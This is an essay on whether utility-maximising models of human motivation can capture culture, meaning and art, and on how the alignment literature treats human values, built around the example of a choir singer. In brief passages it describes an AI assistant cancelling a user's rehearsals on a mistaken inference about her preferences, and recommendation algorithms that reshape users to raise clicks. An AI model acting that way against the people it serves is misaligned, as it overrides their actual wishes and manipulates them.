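# Whether utility-maximising models of human motivation can represent culture, meaning and art

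## What a utility model is and what it is said to leave out

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. Modelling someone as a utility maximiser means assuming that such a rule fits what she wants, and that she picks the option with the highest number, or the highest average number when the outcome is uncertain. Much of modern economics rests on this assumption. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted it both to describe people and to design machines meant to serve them.

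Critics from anthropology, social theory and philosophy object that the model leaves out much of what people live for: shared meaning, works of art, and the way both change over the centuries. Defenders answer that a utility function can range over anything a person cares about, whether a pay rise or a requiem. The two sides disagree partly about people and partly because they often use the words "utility" and "represent" differently.

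For example, a woman might spend three evenings a week, unpaid, with an amateur choir whose repertoire goes back several centuries. If an employer then offers her paid work on the same evenings, can a utility function represent what she cares about when she decides whether to take it?

### Three things called utility

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham defined utility as whatever in an object tends to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", which he treated as the same thing. He also held that pain and pleasure, his "two sovereign masters", determine what people will do as well as what they ought to do. On this view, a singer goes to rehearsal for the pleasure of it, or to avoid the pain of staying away, and would take a different job if it promised a better balance of pleasure over pain.

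Economists gradually gave "utility" another meaning. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) call Bentham's notion "experienced utility" and the modern one "decision utility", which is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One gives him a painful shock every time he uses it, but he never remembers the shock, so each morning he is indifferent between them. The toasters therefore have equal decision utility despite their very different experienced utility.

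The gap also appears in people with ordinary memories. Kahneman and colleagues describe a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, in which doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after examining a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, though for many patients less painful than what came just before. The patients who had the extra minute remembered the whole procedure as less bad. In related studies, people generally chose to repeat whichever episode they remembered as least unpleasant, even when it involved more discomfort in total. So if the singer picks the choir over the job, an observer learns something about the choir's decision utility but rather little about how much she enjoys singing in it.

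In AI, the closest counterpart to utility is reward, a number that a system learns to increase. Researchers often assume that the utility of a course of action is the sum of the rewards at each step. For chatbots, the reward usually comes from people's comparisons of answers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A language model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater (or, increasingly, another model) picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, which scores outputs by how much it predicts people will prefer them. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

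To infer scores from picks, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one, set out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), is that a person chooses an option c with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of c). At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she picks the best option more reliably. With β = 1, raters would prefer an answer that scores one point above its rival about 73 per cent of the time. A reward model fitted this way estimates decision utility for those raters and those comparisons. Researchers often treat it as more than that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that people in the field variously read "reward" as how desirable a state is in itself, a biological signal that promotes learning, or a way of marking out goals.

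### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave decision utility an exact form in 1944. They proved a representation theorem, which is a proof that a utility function can describe any preferences that obey certain axioms. The preferences in question are over lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four axioms, which for the singer come to this:

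- Completeness: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes the choir at least as much as the job, and the job at least as much as an empty evening, then she likes the choir at least as much as an empty evening.
- Continuity: if the job ranks between the choir and an empty evening, there is some gamble between those two that is exactly as good to her as the job for certain.
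- Independence: if she likes the choir at least as much as the job, she also likes a gamble with the choir as one of its prizes at least as much as the same gamble with the job in its place, whatever the other prize may be.

Her preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function u such that she ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's u times its probability.

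Suppose she ranks the choir first, the job second and empty evenings last. Set u(choir) = 1 and u(empty) = 0. To place the job on this scale, ask what chance of the choir, with empty evenings otherwise, would be as good to her as the job for certain. If her answer is three in four, then u(job) = 0.75. Now suppose that the choir may fold this year, that it has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and that the employer will not wait. Turning down the job has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. That beats 0.75, so she stays with the choir. If the chance of survival were 70 per cent she would take the job. (In real life nobody hands her these probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage later proved a similar theorem for people who have to rely on their own beliefs.)

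The numbers themselves mean very little. Multiplying each by 4 and adding 1 gives the three outcomes scores of 5, 4 and 1. Turning down the job is now worth 4.2 against 4, and she makes the same choice. Since the zero and the unit are arbitrary, the theorem cannot show that the choir is worth more to her than football is to her neighbour.

The axioms restrict how the singer's preferences fit together but not what she prefers, so they don't require her to be selfish or to seek pleasure. A miser could satisfy all four, and so could a woman who found every rehearsal tedious and came only for the sake of the other altos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats the selfish reading as a common misconception, which it traces to the many economic models that do assume selfish preferences. A modeller may also count features of an act as part of its outcome, such as that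 it involves telling a lie or, in the singer's case, that it keeps a promise. Evidence that people make sacrifices for art therefore counts against Bentham's psychology, or against the self-interested "economic man", but not against the theorem.

If any feature may go into the description of an outcome, a modeller can make almost any behaviour look consistent, and the theory risks becoming empty as a standard of rationality. Some philosophers respond by restricting which features may count. Others accept the result and use the theory to organise a description of someone's beliefs and desires, without treating it as a standard that person could fail to meet. Real preferences may also violate the theory's axioms. Completeness is the most doubtful axiom here, at least if a preference is a judgement about what is better rather than whatever a person ends up doing.

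### Four things "represent" can mean

In the theorem, "represent" means only that the order of the numbers matches the order of a person's preferences. People who argue about culture usually want more than this from a model, but they don't all want the same thing.

A utility model should at least reproduce the choices a person has already made, but this requirement is very easy to meet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function that fits these choices gives apples a higher value than oranges. Another gives a value of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. The second fits the record perfectly but doesn't help predict what the person will buy next week.

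Prediction is harder, because the model has to carry over to cases outside the record. A model built on "unpaid singing, three evenings a week" cannot predict whether the singer would still refuse the job if the choir dropped its old repertoire for film songs, or if it kept the repertoire but moved to another town. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that modellers who do not know why people prefer things are unlikely to extend those preferences to new options in ways those people would endorse. That is plausible, but it is an empirical claim. With enough records of enough singers, a model might predict quite well without containing anything that people would recognise as a reason.

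A model can also be asked to explain a singer's choices by her own reasons. She might mention a promise to the conductor, the beauty of the music, or the generations of singers who kept it going before her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expected utility theory lacks the concepts to describe why someone has the preferences she has. The encyclopedia points to a more general framework, by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in which preferences depend on the properties a person sees in each option. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career before relationships, a ranking that looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. Similarly, a singer who loves the music and a singer who dreads her mother's disapproval could have the same utility function. A defender of the model can treat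 "sings out of love" and "sings out of dread" as separate outcomes, but only after learning from outside the model that the distinction matters.

Last, a model can serve as a target for someone who acts on the singer's behalf, such as a friend, a lawyer or an AI assistant with access to her calendar. A model that predicts well may still be a bad target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler models cannot rule out the hypothesis that a person acts to frustrate her own preferences, because it fits her behaviour as well as the hypothesis that she acts to satisfy them. An assistant that accepted the first hypothesis would correctly predict which rehearsals the singer attends, but would cancel them because it inferred that she prefers to miss them. Explanation may matter less for this purpose than critics suppose, since a tactful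 friend can keep her Tuesday evenings free for years without knowing what she sees in the music. But both the friend and the assistant must decide whether to serve what she chooses or what she enjoys.

### Culture, meaning and art

In this dispute, culture means the practices, symbols, norms and standards that members of a group share and learn from one another. The choir's culture includes its repertoire, its way of pronouncing Latin and its idea of a good performance. No single singer created these, and most of them will remain after any given singer leaves.

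"Meaning" has two senses that are easily confused. An act has meaning for the people who share a practice when it signifies something to them, as standing for a hymn signifies respect. A life or an activity has meaning when it seems worthwhile to the person living it. A singer might know what each gesture in a service signifies and still find the service pointless. Art includes works and performances that people make and judge for their beauty, skill or expressive power, and the traditions in which they learn to make and judge them.

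Critics of utility models borrow the distinction between thick and thin concepts to describe what they say the models leave out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* (2016) roughly defines a thick concept as a specific evaluative concept that is also substantially descriptive. "Courageous" and "generous" are standard examples, and "gaudy" is one from aesthetics. Calling a costume gaudy criticises it and also describes roughly how it looks. "Good" and "wrong" are thin because they evaluate with hardly any description. How evaluation and description combine is disputed, and Vayrynen's *Thick Ethical Concepts* (2016) treats this as one of four basic questions about such terms. The critics stress that "preferred" is about as thin as a concept can be. If a conductor prefers a performance she calls reverent to one she calls merely correct, a utility function represents this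 only by giving the first a higher number.

Anthropologists have a related term from Clifford Geertz, "thick description", for an account of an act that includes what the act means to those who take part. Edelman and colleagues draw on both uses of "thick" when they call for "thick models of value".

A constitutive rule makes an act count as a particular kind of act. The rules of chess, for example, make moving a piece of wood to a certain square count as checkmate. A rule against talking during the game is not constitutive, because people could play chess without it. Much of what the singer does depends on constitutive rules. People making sounds in a church at dusk are singing vespers only because a tradition makes that sequence of words and music count as vespers. This is awkward for any model that starts from one person's ranking of her options, because "sing vespers" is one of her options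 only as long as other people keep the practice going.

### Omission, inability and damage

Critics make three separate claims about utility models, often in the same breath.

The mildest criticism is that people who write with these models in mind leave culture out. Smart and colleagues checked this by reading 94 papers on AI value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values and that 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them. They judged 66 per cent of the papers thin in their treatment of values and 3 per cent thick. The figure for preferences is more reliable, since annotators agreed on that question about 85 per cent of the time. They agreed on whether a paper was thin or thick only 53 per cent of the time, which by one standard measure is barely better than chance. The sample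 is also skewed towards work on preferences and feedback, because it grew from papers that cite four well-known works, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles.

The claim that utility models cannot represent culture, meaning and art concerns the limits of the mathematics, so a survey of what writers have left out cannot settle it. It calls for proofs, counterexamples and philosophical argument, and the answer depends on what "represent" means. Defenders win easily if it means reproducing past choices, but critics have a strong initial advantage if it means giving the singer's reasons. Edelman and colleagues are more careful than their rhetoric suggests. They write that utility functions have no place for justifications "without impractically large state spaces", which concedes that a large enough model might have room for them. They also define the approach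 they attack as one in which preferences carry no information about their origin, justification or social meaning, so part of the inability follows from the definition. The open questions are whether anyone could build the richer model, and whether it would still be a utility model in any interesting sense.

The claim of damage is that culture suffers because people or machines act on a utility model. Edelman and colleagues describe how this might happen on a social network. A user's desire for meaningful connection becomes a count of daily active users for the platform, then ad impressions for advertisers, then quarterly revenue for the market. This mechanism is believable, but showing that the model of motivation did the harm would require comparisons that rule out other causes. A company that depends on advertising might chase attention whatever its engineers believed about human nature.

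A utility model can do damage by leaving out things it could have included. For example, thirty singers in a choir might each have a scheduling assistant that counts only pay and reported enjoyment, although its designers could have included much more. Each assistant occasionally suggests an extra shift, and each suggestion is reasonable on its own. Attendance falls, and the choir can no longer cover all the parts. Its chance of lasting the year drops from 80 to 70 per cent, which makes the job a better choice than the choir by each singer's own utility function.

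## What futurist and AI-safety texts say about human motives

The claim that writers on AI leave culture out is easier to check than the other two, because it can be compared with what they have written. Research papers on alignment seldom discuss what people live for, but futurists' essays and books about the next thousand or million years discuss it at length. They mention music and beauty fairly often, though seldom in the role that an anthropologist would give them.

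### Ninety-four alignment papers

Smart and colleagues built their sample from four works with more than 1,000 citations each. The oldest, from 2017, is about training systems on people's comparisons, and the other three are about language assistants. The team collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these works, ranked them by citations, and dropped those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Each of the remaining 94 papers went to two co-authors, who answered thirteen questions about it. Every question had two possible answers and a third for unclear cases. The first draft of the questionnaire did not ask whether a paper defined values, because the team assumed that papers on value alignment would, but they added the question after an initial round of reading.

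One review classified 87 per cent of the papers it covered as relying on utility maximisation, openly or by implication, 90 per cent as treating values as measurable, and 53 per cent as treating values as static. It found that 91 per cent did not mention a particular group of people whose values a system should follow.

The 87 per cent figure is fairly reliable for this sample, since annotators agreed on that question 84 per cent of the time, but the sample is unusual. As Smart and colleagues point out, learning from human feedback has utility maximisation built in, and the sample leans towards such work. Starting from four papers on machine ethics might have produced a much lower figure. The sample also stops before *Full-Stack Alignment* and other recent work that takes up the critics' complaints.

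The answers were least reliable on the questions that bear most directly on culture. Two people reading the same paper agreed only 51 per cent of the time on whether it treated values as static, and about as often on whether it treated them as thin or thick. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where chance scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, was 0.13 for static values and 0.24 for thin ones. The questionnaire also counted values as static if a paper did not explain how they change, so a paper that never raised the subject was classed with one that held that values stay fixed. The category is a reasonable measure of omission, but it does not show what researchers think about history.

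Smart and colleagues also collected passages in which researchers discuss values in ordinary words, and several seem to limit which questions about values the research will address. Ouyang and colleagues, in a 2022 paper on training the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions, write that they aligned it to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers", not to human values more broadly. Burns and colleagues (2023) assume that researchers can align a machine well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling the hard questions about values. Leike and colleagues (2018) call their approach agnostic about ethics and law, provided that people supply enough feedback. Researchers can design such methods without a theory of human motives, but the methods may still suit some values better than others.

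Smart and colleagues think that anyone who optimises for preferences must believe, at a minimum, that values are individual, rational, static and all of one kind. That goes too far. An engineer who fits a reward model to people's choices has to assume that a single score will predict those choices tolerably well, but she can assume this while believing that the raters had a dozen different things in mind. It does follow that culture enters the reward model only through the raters. One paper in the sample treats taste as a setting, listing "humorous", "philosophical" and "creative" alongside "concise" as qualities to optimise for. In another, researchers trained a model on Chinese laws and morality texts, so a tradition supplied the standard, but Smart and colleagues present this as rare.

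The criticism that papers of this type omit culture, meaning and art is correct for those published up to 2024. The strongest evidence is that the papers give no definitions and name no group. Annotators agreed 75 per cent of the time on the first point and 80 per cent on the second.

### Four preferentist theses

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the outlook behind such papers the preferentist approach, by which they mean four theses:

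- People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
- To be a rational agent is to maximise expected utility, and researchers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system is aligned with one person if it does as much as it can to satisfy her preferences.
- An AI system is aligned with several people if it does as much as it can to satisfy their preferences taken together.

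Only the first thesis is about human motives. A vicar might reject it, believing that no function could describe the mixture of devotion, habit and some fear of the conductor that brings the singer to rehearsal, and still want her AI assistant to do as she prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore describe the theses as a cluster of views rather than a single theory, though they argue that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. They also grant that the first thesis has been enormously successful in economics, and that supporters of the approach have listed many of its difficulties, including preferences that change and preferences hostile to other people.

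None of the four theses concerns where preferences come from, so culture is absent from all of them. This is not quite a second, independent finding of omission, because Smart and colleagues used the analysis by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues as one of their starting points. People who start from the idea that preferences have displaced values will probably see that pattern in an ambiguous paper.

### Yudkowsky on complex values and fun

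Futurists often take a broader view of human motives. In *Complexity of value*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays shaped much of the vocabulary of AI safety, argues against the idea that people want one simple thing. He starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, which includes beauty, aesthetic experience and self-expression, as well as health, knowledge, friendship, justice and adventure.

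Yudkowsky thinks that the items do not reduce to one another, and he tests this by imagining a machine whose only goal is happiness. While it is weak, it may give people a little more freedom, since freedom tends to make them happier. Once it is powerful, it will look for the most efficient method, which might be a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all. Anyone who objects to that outcome values freedom as more than a means to happiness. The same test works for the choir. If the singer would refuse a device that gave her the pleasure of singing without the song, then Bentham's account of her is wrong. Yudkowsky cites Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure as an example of a failed simplification.

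Yudkowsky gives a more general reason to expect simplifications of human values to fail: most long strings of data have no short description. Fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. The argument is weaker than it looks, because it applies to random strings, whereas human values have common causes that might make them shorter to describe. Yudkowsky acknowledges one version of this objection, that a fairly simple program might in principle identify human values by rerunning evolution until something like humanity emerged. He rules this out as a practical method because of the computing power it would need and the suffering it would cause.

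In *Value is Fragile*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he adds that losing one component of human value could ruin the whole. A mind with every human value except boredom might replay a single perfect experience until the end of time. Another might enjoy the feeling of discovery for ever without discovering anything. These thought experiments do not establish how much of human value could go missing before the rest became worthless, but they make it hard to call his view of motivation crude. He rejects Bentham's psychology but keeps the mathematics of utility, assuming throughout that all this complexity would go into an AI's "preferences or utility function".

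Frankena's list draws on many cultures, but only for what they have in common, so it leaves out whatever belongs to just one of them. It includes beauty but no particular liturgy, and good reputation but not the standards by which altos judge one another.

Yudkowsky's account of where human motives come from has a similar gap. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, also on Read the Sequences, he explains that natural selection favours only the spread of genes, but that it produced animals with many separate rewards. People therefore pursue "a thousand shards of desire" whether or not these still help them reproduce. His examples include singing, dancing, chocolate, sex with birth control and the music of Bach on a CD. If this is right, it explains why people sing, but not why one choir sings a sixteenth-century mass while another, with much the same genes, sings sea shanties. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky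 does trace values to humanity's long history as well as to evolution, but he says little there about what that history contributed.

Yudkowsky's "fun theory" is closer to daily life. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Fun Theory*, its purpose is to keep curiosity and the love of learning alive in a future where people have satisfied all their needs and might run out of challenges. His *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) condenses it into advice for imagining a world worth living in. Such a world should offer novelty and hard challenges, and people's lives there should add up to a story. People should do things for themselves, as their ancestors did when they whittled their own flutes and played their own music. They should also live in groups small enough for each person to matter, and some will care about common projects and high ideals.

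Yudkowsky mentions hymns only as a warning. He remarks that singing them does not sound like endless fun, but that believers can't say so because they are supposed to enjoy praying. (A commenter who had spent two years at a Bible college replied that the Book of Revelation mentions hymns during the apocalypse, but never as the way people spend eternity.) A choir singer might agree that the fourth verse drags and still want to sing it, because her congregation sings the hymn at funerals. Yudkowsky judges hymns by the singer's experience, and none of his 31 laws recommends a ritual or an inherited tradition.

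Yudkowsky does address historical change. He expects that Benjamin Franklin would find parts of the present horrifying precisely because they are improvements, and he tells writers that they are on the right track if their ideals change as they write. His proposal for "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, also allows values to develop. He warns that his list is incomplete and admits that he forgot humour.

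### Russell on what preferences cover

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell defines human intelligence as the extent to which people's actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, without specifying those objectives. He proposes three principles for machines. A machine should aim only to realise human preferences as fully as possible, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them ultimately from what people do. These preferences are "all-encompassing" and cover anything a person might care about, however far in the future, including a singer's choir and her hope that it will outlive her.

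Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, objected that no single conception of the good life suits all times and peoples. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels printed Russell's reply that nobody he knows in the field thinks otherwise. Russell wants to keep "values" in the moral sense out of machines. In the technical sense, he says, value is roughly the same as utility and measures how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". He would have machines learn a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth. He thinks an AI that maximised the sum of everyone's utilities would then respect cultural differences automatically. A decision that affected only people in China would reflect their supposedly communitarian values, one that affected only Americans would reflect their supposed individualism, and one that affected both would require a compromise, as it would for the United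 Nations.

This answers the complaint that alignment researchers want to impose one list of values on everybody. It has a technical weakness, though, because each person's utilities have their own arbitrary scale and can't be added up without a further assumption about how the scales compare. It also treats culture only as a difference between individuals, so a choir of thirty counts for as much as its members, and anyone else who cares, want it to count. Russell could reasonably ask who else should have a say. Critics who think that a practice matters independently of what individuals want, or that it forms their preferences in the first place, will not accept that adding up those preferences settles the matter.

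Russell recognises that preferences can be formed, so the charge that these writers treat values as static does not apply to him. *Human Compatible* opens with a warning about the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Their designers wanted them to maximise clicks, and one way to do this is to change users so that their clicks become easier to predict.

A harder problem is what a person is supposed to rank. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the last third of the book, describes Russell's answer as a choice between whole future lives, as if the person could watch each one as a film. It objects that there are too many possible lives for anyone to imagine, and that somebody would have to decide which details to leave out. That decision matters for culture. A film of the singer's life would show her at rehearsal, but it would end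 at her death and omit what she hopes will happen to the choir afterwards, unless someone had thought to add it.

Some longtermists, who give great weight to the interests of people in the far future, apply a similar measure to entire civilisations. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a near-ideal future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50-50 gamble between that near-ideal future and early extinction is better than the certainty of the other. The same method placed the singer's job offer on a scale between the choir and an empty evening. Forethought concedes that some reasonable moral views do not allow such comparisons. Even under views that do, someone has to judge what a civilisation would lose without polyphony.

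### Bostrom and Chakrabarti on art without need

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what purpose people would have in a "solved world", where machines do everything that people can do, and do it better. Work has gone, and so have many of the reasons for effort outside work. Bostrom thinks that much could still make life good, including pleasure, rich experience, activities pursued for their own sake, and goals that people set themselves, as players do in a game. He also includes what he calls sociocultural entanglement. For instance, if a tradition requires people to keep it up themselves, a machine cannot do it for them. If a robot sings vespers in the congregation's place, the congregation has not sung them, however beautiful the robot's voice. This is quite close to the idea of a constitutive rule.

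In *After Interregnum, Indra's Net*, an essay for a 2023 arts festival, Kanad Chakrabarti considers the importance of art if AI systems replaced humanity. Chakrabarti assumes that a universe containing only computation for production or expansion would be worth little, and proposes that art is one thing that would make it worth more, since people value beauty mostly for its own sake. This raises the question of whether an artificial successor would make art.

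Chakrabarti begins with why people make art. Human senses reward pattern and novelty, displays of skill may have helped to attract mates, and objects and images carried ideas between generations and bound groups together. Few of these reasons would apply to a superintelligence, which would have no mates to impress and perhaps no young to teach. Several superintelligences might read one another's code directly, and so have little use for a medium that people enjoy partly because it is ambiguous. A single one would have no audience, but Chakrabarti suggests that it might simulate its human creators, much as people visit museums, or make gifts for aliens it expected to meet, or create for no reason at all. Chakrabarti tentatively concludes that a superintelligence would make art, because evolution tends to reuse the tools it has and art has already served many purposes. This prediction is weak,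 because the earlier argument has removed most of those purposes. But Chakrabarti treats art as something that passes between people who cannot see into each other's minds, and in that respect gives culture a larger role than Yudkowsky does.

### The critics' case

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan traces talk of superintelligence to the 1950s and the RAND Corporation, a think tank where strategists treated nuclear war as a problem of calculation. He argues that intelligence there came to mean calculation "divorced from culture or politics", and that the idea passed through early computer science to Yudkowsky's circle, to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and to the effective altruists, who try to calculate how to do the most good. Russell's definition of intelligence roughly fits this description. But O'Sullivan's history is a sketch, without the letters, budgets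 or teaching materials that would show who influenced whom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern published their utility theory before RAND existed, and Bentham was writing about utility a century and a half earlier. O'Sullivan also writes mainly about how these writers picture machines, and someone who defines intelligence as calculation can still have a rich theory of what people want.

ArtReview's *Why Effective Altruists Fear Art* is more directly accusatory. It reports finding almost nothing by effective altruists about art except advice to stop spending money on it, and speculates that art threatens them because nobody can say how many lives a painting has saved. The first observation, even if accurate, is about priorities for giving rather than human motives. For example, someone may think the next thousand pounds should buy mosquito nets and still spend every free evening singing in a choir.

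The essay makes a better argument with its example of the Cueva de las Manos, a cave in Argentina where people left handprints thousands of years ago. Nobody knows quite why they did it, and they could not have known what later visitors would see there, yet the prints have become a kind of gift. Much of the prints' present value depends on what later people made of them, which no record of the makers' preferences could contain. This is true even if, as a defender of utility-maximising models could say, the makers may have preferred to leave something behind.

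The anthropologist Sonja Schmer-Galunder (2025), in *Anthropology for AI*, objects to treating people as separate, rational maximisers of utility. In her view, this is one culture's idea of a human being, which AI developers have mistaken for human nature. For example, a system built for efficiency might treat a gift as an object of merely symbolic value and fail to account for the bond it creates and the obligation to give something in return. She warns that such systems may destroy the practices that create meaning, and compares them to the German foresters who replaced mixed woodland with rows of identical trees, which yielded well for a time and then sickened.

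The warning rests on that analogy, since she describes no practice that an optimising system has destroyed. The gift is also an uncertain example, because a modeller who knows about the bond and the obligation can count them as part of the outcome. She also belongs to a small circle of critics. She and Andrew Smart have published together, and Smart and colleagues cite her work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent readings of the field would be.

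Even so, Schmer-Galunder identifies something that the futurists' essays mostly lack. She claims that people acquire many of their values by taking part in a practice, rather than arriving with them already formed. The essays do recognise art and a variety of motives. Yudkowsky lists art among the things people value for their own sake, and Chakrabarti makes it the test of a worthwhile future. But the singer may have joined the choir for company and learned only after several winters to care whether the tenors breathe in the middle of a phrase. Bostrom's remarks on tradition leave room for a story like hers. *31 Laws of Fun* covers challenge, novelty and small groups of friends, but it has no law about the older singers who taught her what to listen for.

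## What a utility function can and cannot encode

Defenders of utility functions can point out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For the singer, one such function assigns 1 to exactly what she did last week and 0 to every other way she could have spent the week. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes that even a creature that only twitches maximises some utility function.

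This is the defenders' strongest point, because no liturgy, painting or act of sacrifice could refute it. For the same reason, it cannot predict what the singer will do next Monday. One function assigns 1 to last week's record followed by a rehearsal, and another assigns 1 to the same record followed by a shift. Both fit everything she has done so far, but they make conflicting predictions. A modeller could instead assign 1 to whatever she would do in each possible situation and 0 to everything else. That function covers next Monday, but nobody could write it down without already knowing what she would do.

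To predict anything, a modeller has to restrict the utility function, for instance by assuming that it depends on only a few features of each outcome or that it adds up the value of separate moments. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms add restrictions on a person's judgements about what is better. A real person may violate any of these restrictions, so the argument about what utility functions cannot represent is about particular restrictions.

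### When neither option is better

Suppose the singer scores her options out of ten, first for music and then for money. The choir gets (8, 3) and the job gets (4, 7). After careful thought, she does not consider either one better. Then the employer raises the pay slightly, which moves the job to (4, 7.2). The new offer is better than the old one, but she still does not consider it better than the choir, which suggests that the choir and the original job were not equally good.

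If the choir and the old offer had been equally good, anything better than the old offer would also have been better than the choir. She does not think the new offer is better than the choir, so the choir and the old offer were not equally good. Since neither was better than the other, her preferences are incomplete. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. No single utility function can reproduce her judgements, because it must rank the choir above the old offer, below it or level with it.

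The argument assumes that her hesitation reflects a real gap in her preferences. But she might have a definite ranking that she hasn't discovered, just as someone may be unable to tell which of two suitcases is heavier, even after a sock is added to one. This explanation is less convincing for a choice that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person could know all the relevant facts and still find no answer. Whether such values are truly incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both, is a philosophical question, but experimenters have looked for such gaps in people's choices.

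The theory's founders, von Neumann and Morgenstern, also had doubts about completeness. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes them as finding it "very dubious" whether the axiom was an appropriate idealisation. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann wrote that all the axioms were implausible as descriptions of people, but that only completeness was hard to accept even as a standard of rationality.

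One remedy is to use several utility functions at once. Suppose the singer is unsure how much music should count against money, but is confident that its share of the total weight is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Each weight gives a different function:

| Weight on music | Choir (8, 3) | Old offer (4, 7) | New offer (4, 7.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.92 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
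| 0.6 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.28 |

She prefers one option to another only when every function ranks it higher. Every function ranks the new offer above the old one, but the functions differ on whether each offer ranks above the choir, so she has no preference between the choir and either offer. If the employer raised the money score above 9, every function would rank the job above the choir, and she would prefer the job.

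Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that this method is quite general. If preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity, a set of utility functions can represent them even when they are incomplete, provided the range of outcomes meets a technical condition. One lottery is then at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. McCarthy and colleagues found that in sufficiently complicated spaces of options, some preferences satisfy independence and the usual continuity axiom but have no such set, so the modeller needs a further condition to guarantee one.

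Aumann himself kept a single function but weakened the requirement on it. If the person prefers one option to another, the function must give the preferred option the higher number, but a higher number need not mean that she prefers that option. The function in the middle row of the table matches every preference the singer has, but it also ranks the new offer above the choir, although she does not. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok point out in a 2002 draft signed Manolo that nobody can recover the original preferences from such a function. An assistant that maximised it would choose something the singer finds acceptable, but would have no way of knowing that she found the choir acceptable too.

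The set of functions keeps this information but does not predict what she will do on Monday, so the modeller has to add a rule for how she chooses in such cases. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), a survey of such models, mentions one in which people tend to stay with what they already have. The survey also describes a simpler scheme that gives each option an interval of utilities. Using the figures in the table, the old offer would cover 5.2 to 5.8 and the new one 5.28 to 5.92. These intervals overlap, so if she preferred one option only when its whole interval lay higher, the scheme would miss her obvious preference for more pay.

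Gaps can also lead her into bad trades. She might trade the new offer for the choir because she does not think the choir is worse, and later, for the same reason, trade the choir for the old offer. She would end up with (4, 7) when she could have had (4, 7.2). She can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option she has already turned down, but her choices then depend on what she has turned down as well as on the options she has now.

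A set of utility functions represents a group rather well, which was one of the reasons the draft gave for studying incomplete preferences. If each of the choir's thirty singers has a function, and the choir prefers a new repertoire only when it scores higher on all thirty, the choir will have no preference about most proposals.

### Values that no amount of money outweighs

Suppose the singer refuses to let an advertiser use the choir's mass at any price. Of three outcomes, she most prefers keeping the mass out of advertisements and receiving £100, then keeping it out and receiving nothing, and last seeing it in an advertisement and receiving nothing. Continuity requires that some gamble between the best and worst outcomes be exactly as good to her as the middle one. But she considers any gamble with even the slightest chance of the advertisement worse than the middle outcome. If there is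 no chance of the advertisement, she gets the £100 for certain, which is better than the middle outcome. No gamble is exactly as good to her as the middle outcome, so continuity fails.

A defender might give the mass a very large value, say a million points, and each pound one point. A maximiser of this function would then turn down £100 for the certain use of the mass in the advertisement, as she does. But it would accept £100 for a one-in-100,000 risk of that use, because the risk lowers the expected score by only ten points. If the mass were worth more points, the maximiser would still accept the £100 at a small enough risk.

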